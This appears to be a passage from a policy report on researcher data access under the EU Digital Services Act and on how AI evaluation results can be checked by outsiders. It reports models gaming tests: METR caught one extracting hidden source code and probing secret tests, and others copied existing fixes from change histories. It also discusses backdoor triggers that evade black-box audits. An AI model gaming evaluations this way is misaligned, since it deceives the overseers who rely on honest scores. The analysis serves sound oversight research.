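By default, X gave successful applicants the equivalent of its "Pro" tier, which it sells for $5,000 a month. Access lasted six months and was limited to one million posts a month. Twitter's earlier academic programme allowed ten times as many posts. The Commission found the volume too small but did not find a breach over the six-month limit.

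X could say with some justification that it was giving each successful applicant something it sold for $30,000. But selling the data undermines one of X's reasons for refusing other applicants. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that data anyone can buy for $5,000 a month can hardly be too sensitive for vetted researchers.

X's terms of service banned scraping, so researchers whom it rejected were not allowed to collect the posts themselves. The ban also affected researchers with API access. An API returns the posts a researcher asks for, but finding out which posts X chose to show users requires looking at what those users saw. The Commission therefore considered independent collection necessary for research into X's recommendation system.

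#### Two hundred seconds for an empty file

The decision includes an even clearer example of delay, from X's advertising archive. Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to publish a searchable archive of the ads they have shown. To search X's archive, users had to pick one EU country, one advertiser and a period. They could not search by the text of an ad or by who had paid for it, so the archive was little use for discovering campaigns they didn't already know about.

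Each report took three minutes and twenty seconds to arrive, even if it was empty. The Commission found that the search tool made the user's browser check for updates exactly 100 times, two seconds apart, before delivering anything. Looking up one advertiser in all 27 EU countries, one report after another, would take an hour and a half. A study by a Paris research institute also found that the archive contained only 58% of the ads shown to a sample of French users, and the Commission's own research corroborated this.

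Eligibility for X's researcher scheme involved some judgement, so people can disagree about it, but it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to make a user wait 200 seconds for an empty file. X maintained that the archive was searchable and reliable.

### X's defence

According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X mainly argued that the Commission had issued no detailed rules or guidance on Article 40(12), and that X therefore had to decide for itself how to balance researchers' requests against its legitimate interests and other laws. X also claimed that it had answered applicants swiftly, had given every rejected applicant reasons, and had gone beyond what the law required.

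The complaint about guidance repeats the fair-warning objection, and it has some force. Article 40 doesn't mention price, and Marsh and Seiling acknowledge that this omission had long worried researchers too. They also say that the meaning of "systemic risk" remains unclear, and that critics had faulted the Commission for giving little feedback on researchers' complaints. A company could honestly have believed in 2023 that it was allowed to charge. A condition about where researchers live, which appears nowhere in the provision, is harder to excuse, and a lack of guidance doesn't excuse leaving emails unanswered.

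X also argued that the unpublicised email address had counted as free access, and that it would not necessarily have mishandled a request just because it had no defined procedure. This defence is purely formal, since researchers can't use a route they haven't been told about. X had a stronger argument when it called comparisons with Twitter's academic programme irrelevant. A company that once gave away more data than the law required doesn't have to keep doing so, though the old programme does show that larger volumes were technically feasible.

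X said that it did not prohibit qualified researchers from scraping and that it had legitimate reasons not to allow scraping indiscriminately. Both claims could be true. Scrapers can overload a service or copy its contents for resale. But a researcher who read the terms would have found a ban, and X could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence that exempted qualified researchers.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee defended X. On 28 January 2026 they published a copy of the Commission's decision and called its reasoning "weak and a pretext for censorship", according to Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 Million X Decision*. House Republicans also objected that the Commission was infringing US sovereignty by demanding data on American content and users for researchers in Europe, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and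 censorious online law after X fine* (2026). The Commission had published its own version of the decision by 22 May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

European law does reach American users' posts in this way, and some Americans will reasonably dislike that. But the posts were already public, X sold them in bulk, and the research must concern risks in the EU. The researcher-access findings are hard to call censorship, because Article 40(12) only lets people read and count posts.

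### Suing for access in Berlin

Fining a company does not necessarily give researchers its data. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit that studies online debate around elections, went to court to get data from X. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case from the winning side's perspective.

DRI had sued X once before, over a project on elections in Germany, and lost because the court thought it had waited too long. Applicants for an emergency order must show that their case is urgent, and German courts may doubt this if the applicant waits more than a month or two after learning of the problem. A researcher who spends two months answering a platform's questions about an application may therefore lose the chance of an emergency order, and an ordinary lawsuit could easily outlast an election.

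For its next project, on Hungary's elections, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused to provide data. A regional court in Berlin dismissed the case because it thought it had no jurisdiction. Companies normally have to be sued where they are established, which for X is Ireland, and few research budgets could cover a lawsuit there. DRI appealed. On 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court treated the refusal as a tort (a civil wrong), so DRI could sue in Germany. It ordered X to give DRI access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June.

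The court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. It rejected X's arguments that only individual people could be researchers and that DRI was "an activist organization with political objectives". Accepting the second argument would have been especially damaging, because many groups that investigate platforms also campaign about what they find.

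Alvarado Rincón and colleagues believe this is the first time a court anywhere has recognised such a right. But the ruling is an emergency order for one project, and other German courts don't have to follow it.

### The remedies of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for correcting its breaches. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to screen applicants better and faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and change its terms so that they no longer prohibit those researchers from scraping. It also promised a faster ad archive with better search. X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit, whose recommendations it has to carry out in full.

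The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient overall, largely because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

Researchers welcomed the promises but doubted their value. X promised to make sure that it does not exclude eligible researchers "in error", and Samuel objects that this wording makes earlier rejections sound like honest mistakes. He also suspects that X may have drawn up the plan mainly to avoid daily penalties. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promised "appropriate volumes" of data without saying what that means. On scraping, X promised only that its terms would not forbid it, so X could still block researchers by technical means.

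Their larger worry is that X could keep all these promises and still supply incomplete data. They base this on an experiment with Instagram and TikTok, which have longer-established research programmes. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, they ran fake user accounts and recorded every post the platforms sent to those accounts. They then requested the same posts through the official research tools of TikTok and Meta, Instagram's owner.

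Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political content. TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok's website sends to a browser with a post. Many of the missing items were the platforms' own labels, such as those showing that a moderator had flagged a post or that the platform had reduced its reach.

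Fake accounts don't behave exactly like real people, so the percentages would probably differ for ordinary users. Privacy is also an argument for a follower threshold, because someone with fifty followers may not expect researchers to collect their posts. That argument is weaker for posts that Instagram itself recommended to strangers.

Bekavac and Palmieri found the gaps only because they had scraped the posts independently. A platform that bans scraping therefore prevents outsiders from checking whether its official data is complete. X's auditor will face the same problem and could confirm that X has an application form and a fee waiver without comparing X's data with what users see. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X hired a different auditor after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits under the DSA.

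#### The challenge in the EU courts

The legal basis for the remedies is also uncertain. X.AI Holdings, a parent company of X, has asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. Failing that, it wants the court to annul the part addressed to X.AI Holdings or cancel some or all of the fines against it, according to EUR-Lex's *Case T-120/26* (2026). In September 2026 the US government announced that it would join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of researchers, has also asked for permission to intervene. Samuel warns that a successful appeal could change the obligations researchers now rely on.

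### What carries over to AI

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brought it under the DSA's strictest rules. The extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions both with and without searching the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

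The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, but it is less clear whether it covers ordinary conversations with the chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. This matters because ChatGPT has more users in the EU than the 159.1 million who use its search function.

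OpenAI will have to give researchers whatever data is "publicly accessible" on ChatGPT's interface. On X this means posts that everyone can see, but a ChatGPT conversation is normally visible to one person. A researcher could argue that ChatGPT's answers to their own questions are public because anyone can ask it a question. On that view, a ban on automated questions would resemble X's ban on scraping. OpenAI could reply that Article 40(12) covers existing data and does not require it to generate more. Neither the X decision nor the Berlin ruling dealt with a chatbot.

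Article 40(4) looks more promising, since researchers could use it to request internal data on, for example, how ChatGPT chooses the sources it cites, but it has started slowly. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators met the platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk that September by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who described several rounds of questions from regulators, a separate application for every platform, and no successful applications so far. Vermeulen and Lemoine, by contrast, write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using such access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. Whichever account is right, giving a regulator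 the decision has not yet made access quick.

The DSA also has a narrower purpose than AI evaluation. It lets researchers study the risks of a service that people in the EU already use. It doesn't oblige a developer to let outsiders test a model before release, and a researcher who only wants to recheck a published coding score would struggle to present that work as research into systemic risks.

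### AI developers' own programmes

Outside such laws, researchers depend on what AI companies choose to offer. The company writes the eligibility rules, judges the applications and can close the account, much as X did, but usually without a regulator to review its decisions. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined the programmes of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, through documents and interviews with researchers. Companies can change their terms at any time, so these findings are better evidence of how such programmes go wrong than of any company's current rules.

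Price was also an obstacle, since developers charge for every question a tester sends. Some offered researchers subsidised access or free credits, which helps people with small budgets but lets the company decide which research to subsidise. Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that developers could favour projects that matched their internal priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They also doubted that the selection was transparent or well-staffed enough for researchers to trust it.

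A rejected applicant to a credits programme can usually still pay the normal price, whereas a researcher who loses an account can't test the model at all. Developers' terms of service typically forbid users to extract dangerous material or get around safety filters. But researchers have to try exactly that to find out whether the filters work, a kind of testing called red teaming. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers enforcing their terms could suspend or close the accounts of people doing red teaming, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process.

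Developers sometimes have a reason to suspend researchers' accounts. When someone repeatedly asks a model how to make a poison, the company can't easily tell from the messages whether that person is doing research or planning to poison someone. It would be reckless to let people continue just because they claimed to be doing research. But the company could let researchers register beforehand, or have a person review their appeals within days. With those milder options available, a permanent ban with no effective appeal is hard to defend.

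Whether suspending researchers' accounts amounts to obstruction depends on whether the developer owed anyone access. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would facilitate "third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities". A company could claim to honour this by setting up a web form for reports, but if it then suspends people who look for vulnerabilities, it hinders discovery. The promise covers both discovery and reporting, so such a company has a poor claim even to formal compliance.

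Researchers also feared lawsuits. Some developers offered a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. Harrington and Vermeulen judged that these promises might be too weak to keep legal risk from deterring research. The company can also still close a tester's account, and few testers will risk losing the access their work depends on.

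In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualified, so that companies could not protect only friendly researchers.

Harrington and Vermeulen likewise asked developers for stronger safe harbours and fast appeals for researchers, and asked policymakers to create an access programme run by an independent intermediary. The intermediary would have no commercial reason to reject a critical project, but it would need enough staff to answer applications promptly and the power to make developers accept its decisions.

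## Releases that cannot be rerun or rechecked

A developer can put its evaluation material online for anyone to download, which avoids arguments about who qualifies for access and means nobody has to apply, pay or wait for an answer. But the files may lack the scoring code or a third of the transcripts, or be in a format that software cannot search, and the model may be gone before anyone tries to rerun the test. How much a gap matters depends on the check. An outsider cannot reproduce a score by rerunning the test if the prompts are missing or the model has been retired, but neither gap prevents them from recomputing the score if the developer has published the model's answers.

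### A score with 150 transcripts missing

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%. It publishes 350 transcripts, each marked pass or fail, including 250 passes. An outsider tries to recompute the score.

If the model failed all 150 tasks whose transcripts are missing, it solved 250 of 500 (50%), and if it passed them all, it solved 400 (80%). An outsider can establish only that the true score lies between 50% and 80%, so the developer's 60% is possible but cannot be confirmed.

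If a test has N tasks and the developer publishes R transcripts, P of them passes, the score lies between P/N and (P + N − R)/N. The width of that range is (N − R)/N, the share of transcripts that are missing, whatever the published ones contain. For a score of 60% on 500 tasks, chance alone gives a range about eight points wide. Omitting more than about 40 transcripts would create a wider range than that.

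If the developer's 60% figure is right, the model passed only 50 of the 150 missing tasks (33%), compared with 71% of the published ones. Leaving out 150 transcripts at random would usually leave between 200 and 220 passes among the rest, so 250 is far more than chance could explain. Either the 60% is wrong or transcripts of failures were much more likely to be missing.

That could have an innocent explanation. An agent that can't solve a task often keeps trying until its time runs out, which produces a very long transcript, so a size limit on uploads would remove mostly failures. Or the developer may have picked the transcripts it liked. It could easily clear up much of the doubt by publishing a list of all 500 tasks, with the verdict on each and a reason for each omission. The outsider could then recompute the total, but would still have to take 150 verdicts on trust.

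A milder version of this happened with a real model, GPT-5. When OpenAI announced it in 2025, the company reported SWE-bench Verified scores on a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 tasks, which it had validated on its own infrastructure. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, or about 357 tasks. Its score on the full set would have been between 71.4% and 76%, depending on how it did on the other 23 tasks. OpenAI disclosed the size of the subset and the reason for it, and the range is narrow enough to matter mainly when comparing GPT-5 with a rival a point or two away.

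### How to count a run in which the model cheated

The range of 50% to 80% assumes that the published verdicts are right. If the outsider reads the 250 passes and finds that the model cheated in 20 of them, the range drops to between 46% and 76%. In some tests, how cheating is scored changes the result by far more than these four points.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by giving the model software tasks of many lengths and working out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

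METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to learn what the secret tests checked.

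METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

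Someone who received only a list of passes and failures, with the cheating runs marked as passes, would have calculated over 270 hours and had no reason to doubt it. With transcripts, an outsider can find the cheating and choose how to count it. The outsider also needs the prompts, because METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. Without the prompts, it is also hard to say whether the model broke a rule or used a method that nobody had forbidden.

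### What OpenAI found in the SWE-bench tests

An outsider who has all the transcripts still needs the scoring code, because the scoring can be wrong. Two OpenAI audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 show roughly how often this happens.

SWE-bench uses bugs that programmers have already fixed in open-source projects, and the model can't see the tests used to check its fix. The tasks, tests and original human fixes are all public, so anyone can examine them.

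According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

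In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One task, from a tool called pylint, described a feature without naming any function, but the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description did not mention. One task from a mathematics project described only one of three bugs that the programmers had fixed at once, but the tests covered all three.

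OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the 500, so a model that did only what the tasks described could hardly score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Further gains would increasingly have to come from guessing what the tests checked for or from having seen the answers.

OpenAI found evidence that models had seen some of the answers to the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. To test for this more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.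 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI could check its competitors' models in this way because the tasks and fixes were public and it needed only ordinary access to the models. But the answers also got into the training data because they were public, which is an argument for keeping test questions secret.

#### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and the share solved by the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined these and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software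 engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The engineers reviewed only what the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445 tasks. Some of the flaws also made the benchmark too easy, because the tests checked too little and incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

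According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an outsider working alone had already audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. The outsider reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it also counted tests that were too lenient. The two audits still found much the same kinds of fault, and someone without OpenAI's resources could do such an audit because the tasks and tests were available.

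OpenAI also had many attempts by its own models, which made the work easier. When several models fail a task with the same sensible solution, the test is probably at fault. Outsiders have to pay to run the models themselves to get that evidence, unless developers publish their transcripts, including the failures.

#### Looking up the fix

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did, because some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. No one could have learned from the tasks or the tests that models were passing this way.

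Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, measured how common this was by using an AI agent to search transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, according to a summary by the software company Hyrax (2026). In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, it had retrieved the existing fix from the change history or the web. When Cursor closed off the history, restricted internet access and reran the test, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

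Those figures are second-hand, and Cursor sells a competing model, although that model's score dropped by a similar amount. If the figures are right, Claude looked up the answer for about 55% of all tasks but scored only 14 points lower when it couldn't. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without help, but nobody could have learned that from the transcripts alone, so Cursor had to rerun the test.

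### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but developers often show users only a summary of it, or none of it. A developer that promises to publish transcripts could therefore release every command the model ran and every answer it gave but leave out the reasoning.

OpenAI found one of its clearest signs of contamination in a model's reasoning. For one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that this setting was added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, and then the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The finished code alone would have shown only that the model included the setting, which could have been a lucky guess. The reasoning showed that the model had information about a later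 version of the project.

A summary is a poor substitute for the full text, because the evidence may be a single remark in thousands of words. Whether a person or another model writes it, the summary will usually keep the main steps of the solution and omit an aside about release notes.

Developers have reasons to hide their models' reasoning from the public. Competitors could use it to train their own models. A developer that published all of it would also be tempted to train its models to reason more presentably, which would make the reasoning less useful as evidence. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

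These reasons support keeping raw reasoning off the public website, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold it from an evaluator who has agreed to confidentiality. OpenAI did give METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. If a developer has promised outside evaluators full transcripts and has the reasoning stored, sending them summaries instead keeps the promise only in form, unless the developer has some further justification.

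### Files that nobody can search, and licences that forbid using them

Complete transcripts that include the model's reasoning can still be useless if they aren't labelled. If a release consists of 500 text files with random names, no task numbers and no verdicts, an outsider has to open each one and work out which bug the model was trying to fix. At ten minutes a file, this takes more than 80 hours before any checking begins. With a table that links each file to its task and verdict, a short program can do the matching in seconds.

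Format can cause the same trouble. If a website displays one transcript at a time and offers no download, a journalist can read a few examples, but a researcher who wants to search all 500 for signs of cheating has to copy them out by hand. Page images are worse, because software has to convert them into text and will make mistakes in the code.

To calculate a score of 60% on 500 tasks, a developer needs a machine-readable record of which tasks the model passed. If it still has that record but publishes unlabelled files, it has chosen to make the score harder for outsiders to check.

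A licence can forbid a check that the released files make possible. OpenAI was able to create SWE-bench Verified because it was free to modify someone else's benchmark. It had each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems reviewed by three experts and published the 500 they approved. If the original licence had forbidden distributing modified versions, OpenAI could have reported the faulty tasks but not released a corrected set. A non-commercial licence could similarly exclude paid auditors, who may be best placed to do the work.

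Other terms restrict what people may say about their results. Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish performance tests without permission. An AI developer could publish all its evaluation files and use the same kind of clause to decide which criticisms of them appear. Companies have some reason to dislike tests by people who set the product up badly, but they can answer those tests in public. When a developer is obliged to let outsiders check a score, a clause that stops them from reporting a discrepancy defeats much of the purpose.

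### Shared standards for logs

Better tools have left testers with much less excuse for messy releases. Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, automatically saves each run as a log in a standard format that includes the settings, messages, tool calls and scores. Testers may still have to remove private or dangerous material before publishing these logs.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, has shown that publishing logs at scale is feasible. In 2025 it tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in more than 21,000 runs that cost about $40,000, and released the logs. The researchers read the logs and found that some agents had searched the web for the benchmark instead of doing the task. Developers that spend far more on testing can't easily argue that sharing logs is impractical.

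Under STREAM, a 2025 standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, developers should explain how they built a test, how they got the model to perform at its best and how they interpreted the result. This helps readers judge whether the test was sensible. But a developer could follow STREAM closely without releasing any transcripts. Withholding them is defensible when they might contain instructions for making a weapon.

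Current practice falls well short of either kind of standard. The low disclosure scores that Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave to agent benchmarks are a bad sign, because those benchmarks were published for others to use. *Every Eval Ever* tries to make results comparable by converting them into one format, but it can't restore a prompt or transcript that the tester never published. Disclosure is also easier to measure than whether the files work, and a well-documented test can still fail when an outsider tries to run it.

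### Models that change or disappear

Complete files don't help someone reproduce a score if the model no longer exists. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to *Google opens up its video-game world builder*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It kept GPT-5.2 Thinking as a legacy option for three months and set its retirement for 5 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. OpenAI had published its findings about GPT-5.2's knowledge of SWE-bench answers only in February 2026.

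Three months is a short time for outside research. An academic group may need that long to get funding for a large test, and reviewers may ask for another experiment a year later. A model removed from ChatGPT may still be available through the programming interface that most testers use, but the developer also decides when to end that access.

Changes are harder to notice than retirements. If a developer updates a model without changing its name, an outsider who reruns an evaluation and gets 52% instead of the reported 60% can't tell whether the original score was wrong or the model has changed. The developer can attribute any discrepancy to the update, and nobody outside the company can show otherwise. Dated versions prevent this if the developer leaves each one unchanged and keeps it available for a stated period.

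Keeping old models available costs money, because they occupy computers that could serve newer ones, and few customers want them. An old model may also have security flaws that the developer doesn't want to leave in service. After withdrawing a model from sale, a developer could still store the weights and run them on request for a researcher who disputes a published result, or give a copy to a government institute. At the very least, it could publish the model's answers before retiring it, so that people can still recompute the scores.

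### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. They show how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict text at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on these figures, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models well enough.

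The measure is called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. For each token that really comes next, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and then averages the results:

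log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI said its models began to solve long-standing open mathematics problems at around 0.76. These scores correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

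Within days, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the figures against the models' release dates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an outside analysis from METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), objected in *gw's Shortform* that METR had left out the most ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The sharp fall would then reflect a company catching up, and would be much weaker evidence of how fast models will improve from now on. gw offered this as the default explanation, without claiming to know it was true.

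Raschka wanted to see the same plot against training compute. If the recent models also used far more compute, the fall would look more like catching up, and if they didn't, OpenAI must have found much better methods. OpenAI's release doesn't allow that test.

Outsiders also can't recompute the figures, because OpenAI measured its models on a fixed, private sample of its own code and doesn't let outsiders use the models in their pretrained state. Some doubts about the figures therefore can't be resolved from outside. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could shift the average even if the model were no better or worse. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape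 of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

OpenAI could deal with most of the token problem without revealing any code, by publishing only the sample's size in bytes and its number of tokens under each tokenisation method. Multiplying a model's log-perplexity by the number of tokens gives its total error on the text, and dividing that by the number of bytes gives a figure that doesn't depend on how the model splits the text into tokens.

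Microsoft has been able to do more than other outsiders. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its own MAI-2 Base model on the private sample and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because both companies divide text the same way. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this access "a special case". Microsoft's result also doesn't confirm any of OpenAI's, because Microsoft tested its own model.

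On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on the measure. The graph came ten days earlier than thezvi had guessed, on the reasoning that securities law would probably delay it because Anthropic had recently gone public. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves, but comparing their levels means little unless the test text is the same. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself listed this difficulty, noting that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text.

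OpenAI and Google have also released useful data on how their own staff use AI at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses it to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart and popular forecasts imply. It mostly leaves Anthropic out of the comparison because the company hasn't released equally detailed data. Outsiders can dispute Naam's interpretation of the figures, but they would need the underlying work records to check the figures themselves.

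None of these companies was obstructing anyone, because no law or pledge required the releases, and Pachocki was open about the limits of his measure. That would change if developers adopted his proposal. Suppose they promised not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.70 without new safeguards. A developer could then test its model on private text of its own choosing and report 0.71, and no outsider could show that the model had already passed the limit. To check such a promise, an independent evaluator would need to run an agreed test on the pretrained model itself.

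## How much model access different questions require

A developer can publish every prompt and transcript from its tests and still give outsiders only black-box access, meaning they can do nothing with the model except send it questions. That is enough for some checks, such as rerunning a test to see whether the model really scores 60%. But outsiders could send it questions for years without finding out whether it contains a secret trigger that makes it write insecure code.

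### The case against black-box audits

The debate largely goes back to 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued in a paper that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of the most advanced models relied mainly on such access.

1. A rigorous audit has to find a model's serious failures, including those that ordinary use rarely triggers.
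2. An auditor with black-box access sees how the model behaves only on the inputs the auditor tries, which are a tiny share of the possible ones.
3. Some serious failures occur only on inputs that an auditor is very unlikely to try.
4. Access to the model's internals helps auditors find some of these failures, or gather evidence that they are absent.
5. A rigorous audit therefore needs more than black-box access.

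Queries can test only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by one particular sequence of three tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion such sequences, and a million queries that each contained a thousand of them would cover only one in 125,000. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer that knows their tests can train the model to behave well on those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

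Access to a model's internals gives auditors better ways to search for failures. Gradients measure how much each small change to an input would push the model towards a given answer, so a program can use them to find inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing. It often finds gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can also find out whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training.

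The internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to get by questioning the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor could find no pandering in many conversations, but might not have tried the right ones. If a classifier can't tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

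The argument is most open to challenge where it assumes that audits are about the worst case, because many are meant to measure ordinary behaviour. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen customer questions without one harmful reply, an auditor can be 95% confident that it would give harmful replies to fewer than about one in 1,000 questions of the same kind. A company choosing a chatbot may not need to know more than that, though the figure means little if an attacker picks the questions.

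Black-box testers of language models also do better than the argument might suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the most effective attacks. Testers can also develop an attack on an open model, whose internals they can see, and then try it on a closed one. They count these transferred attacks as evidence for white-box access because white-box tools produced them, but the attacks also show that an auditor can make some use of those tools without seeing inside the closed model.

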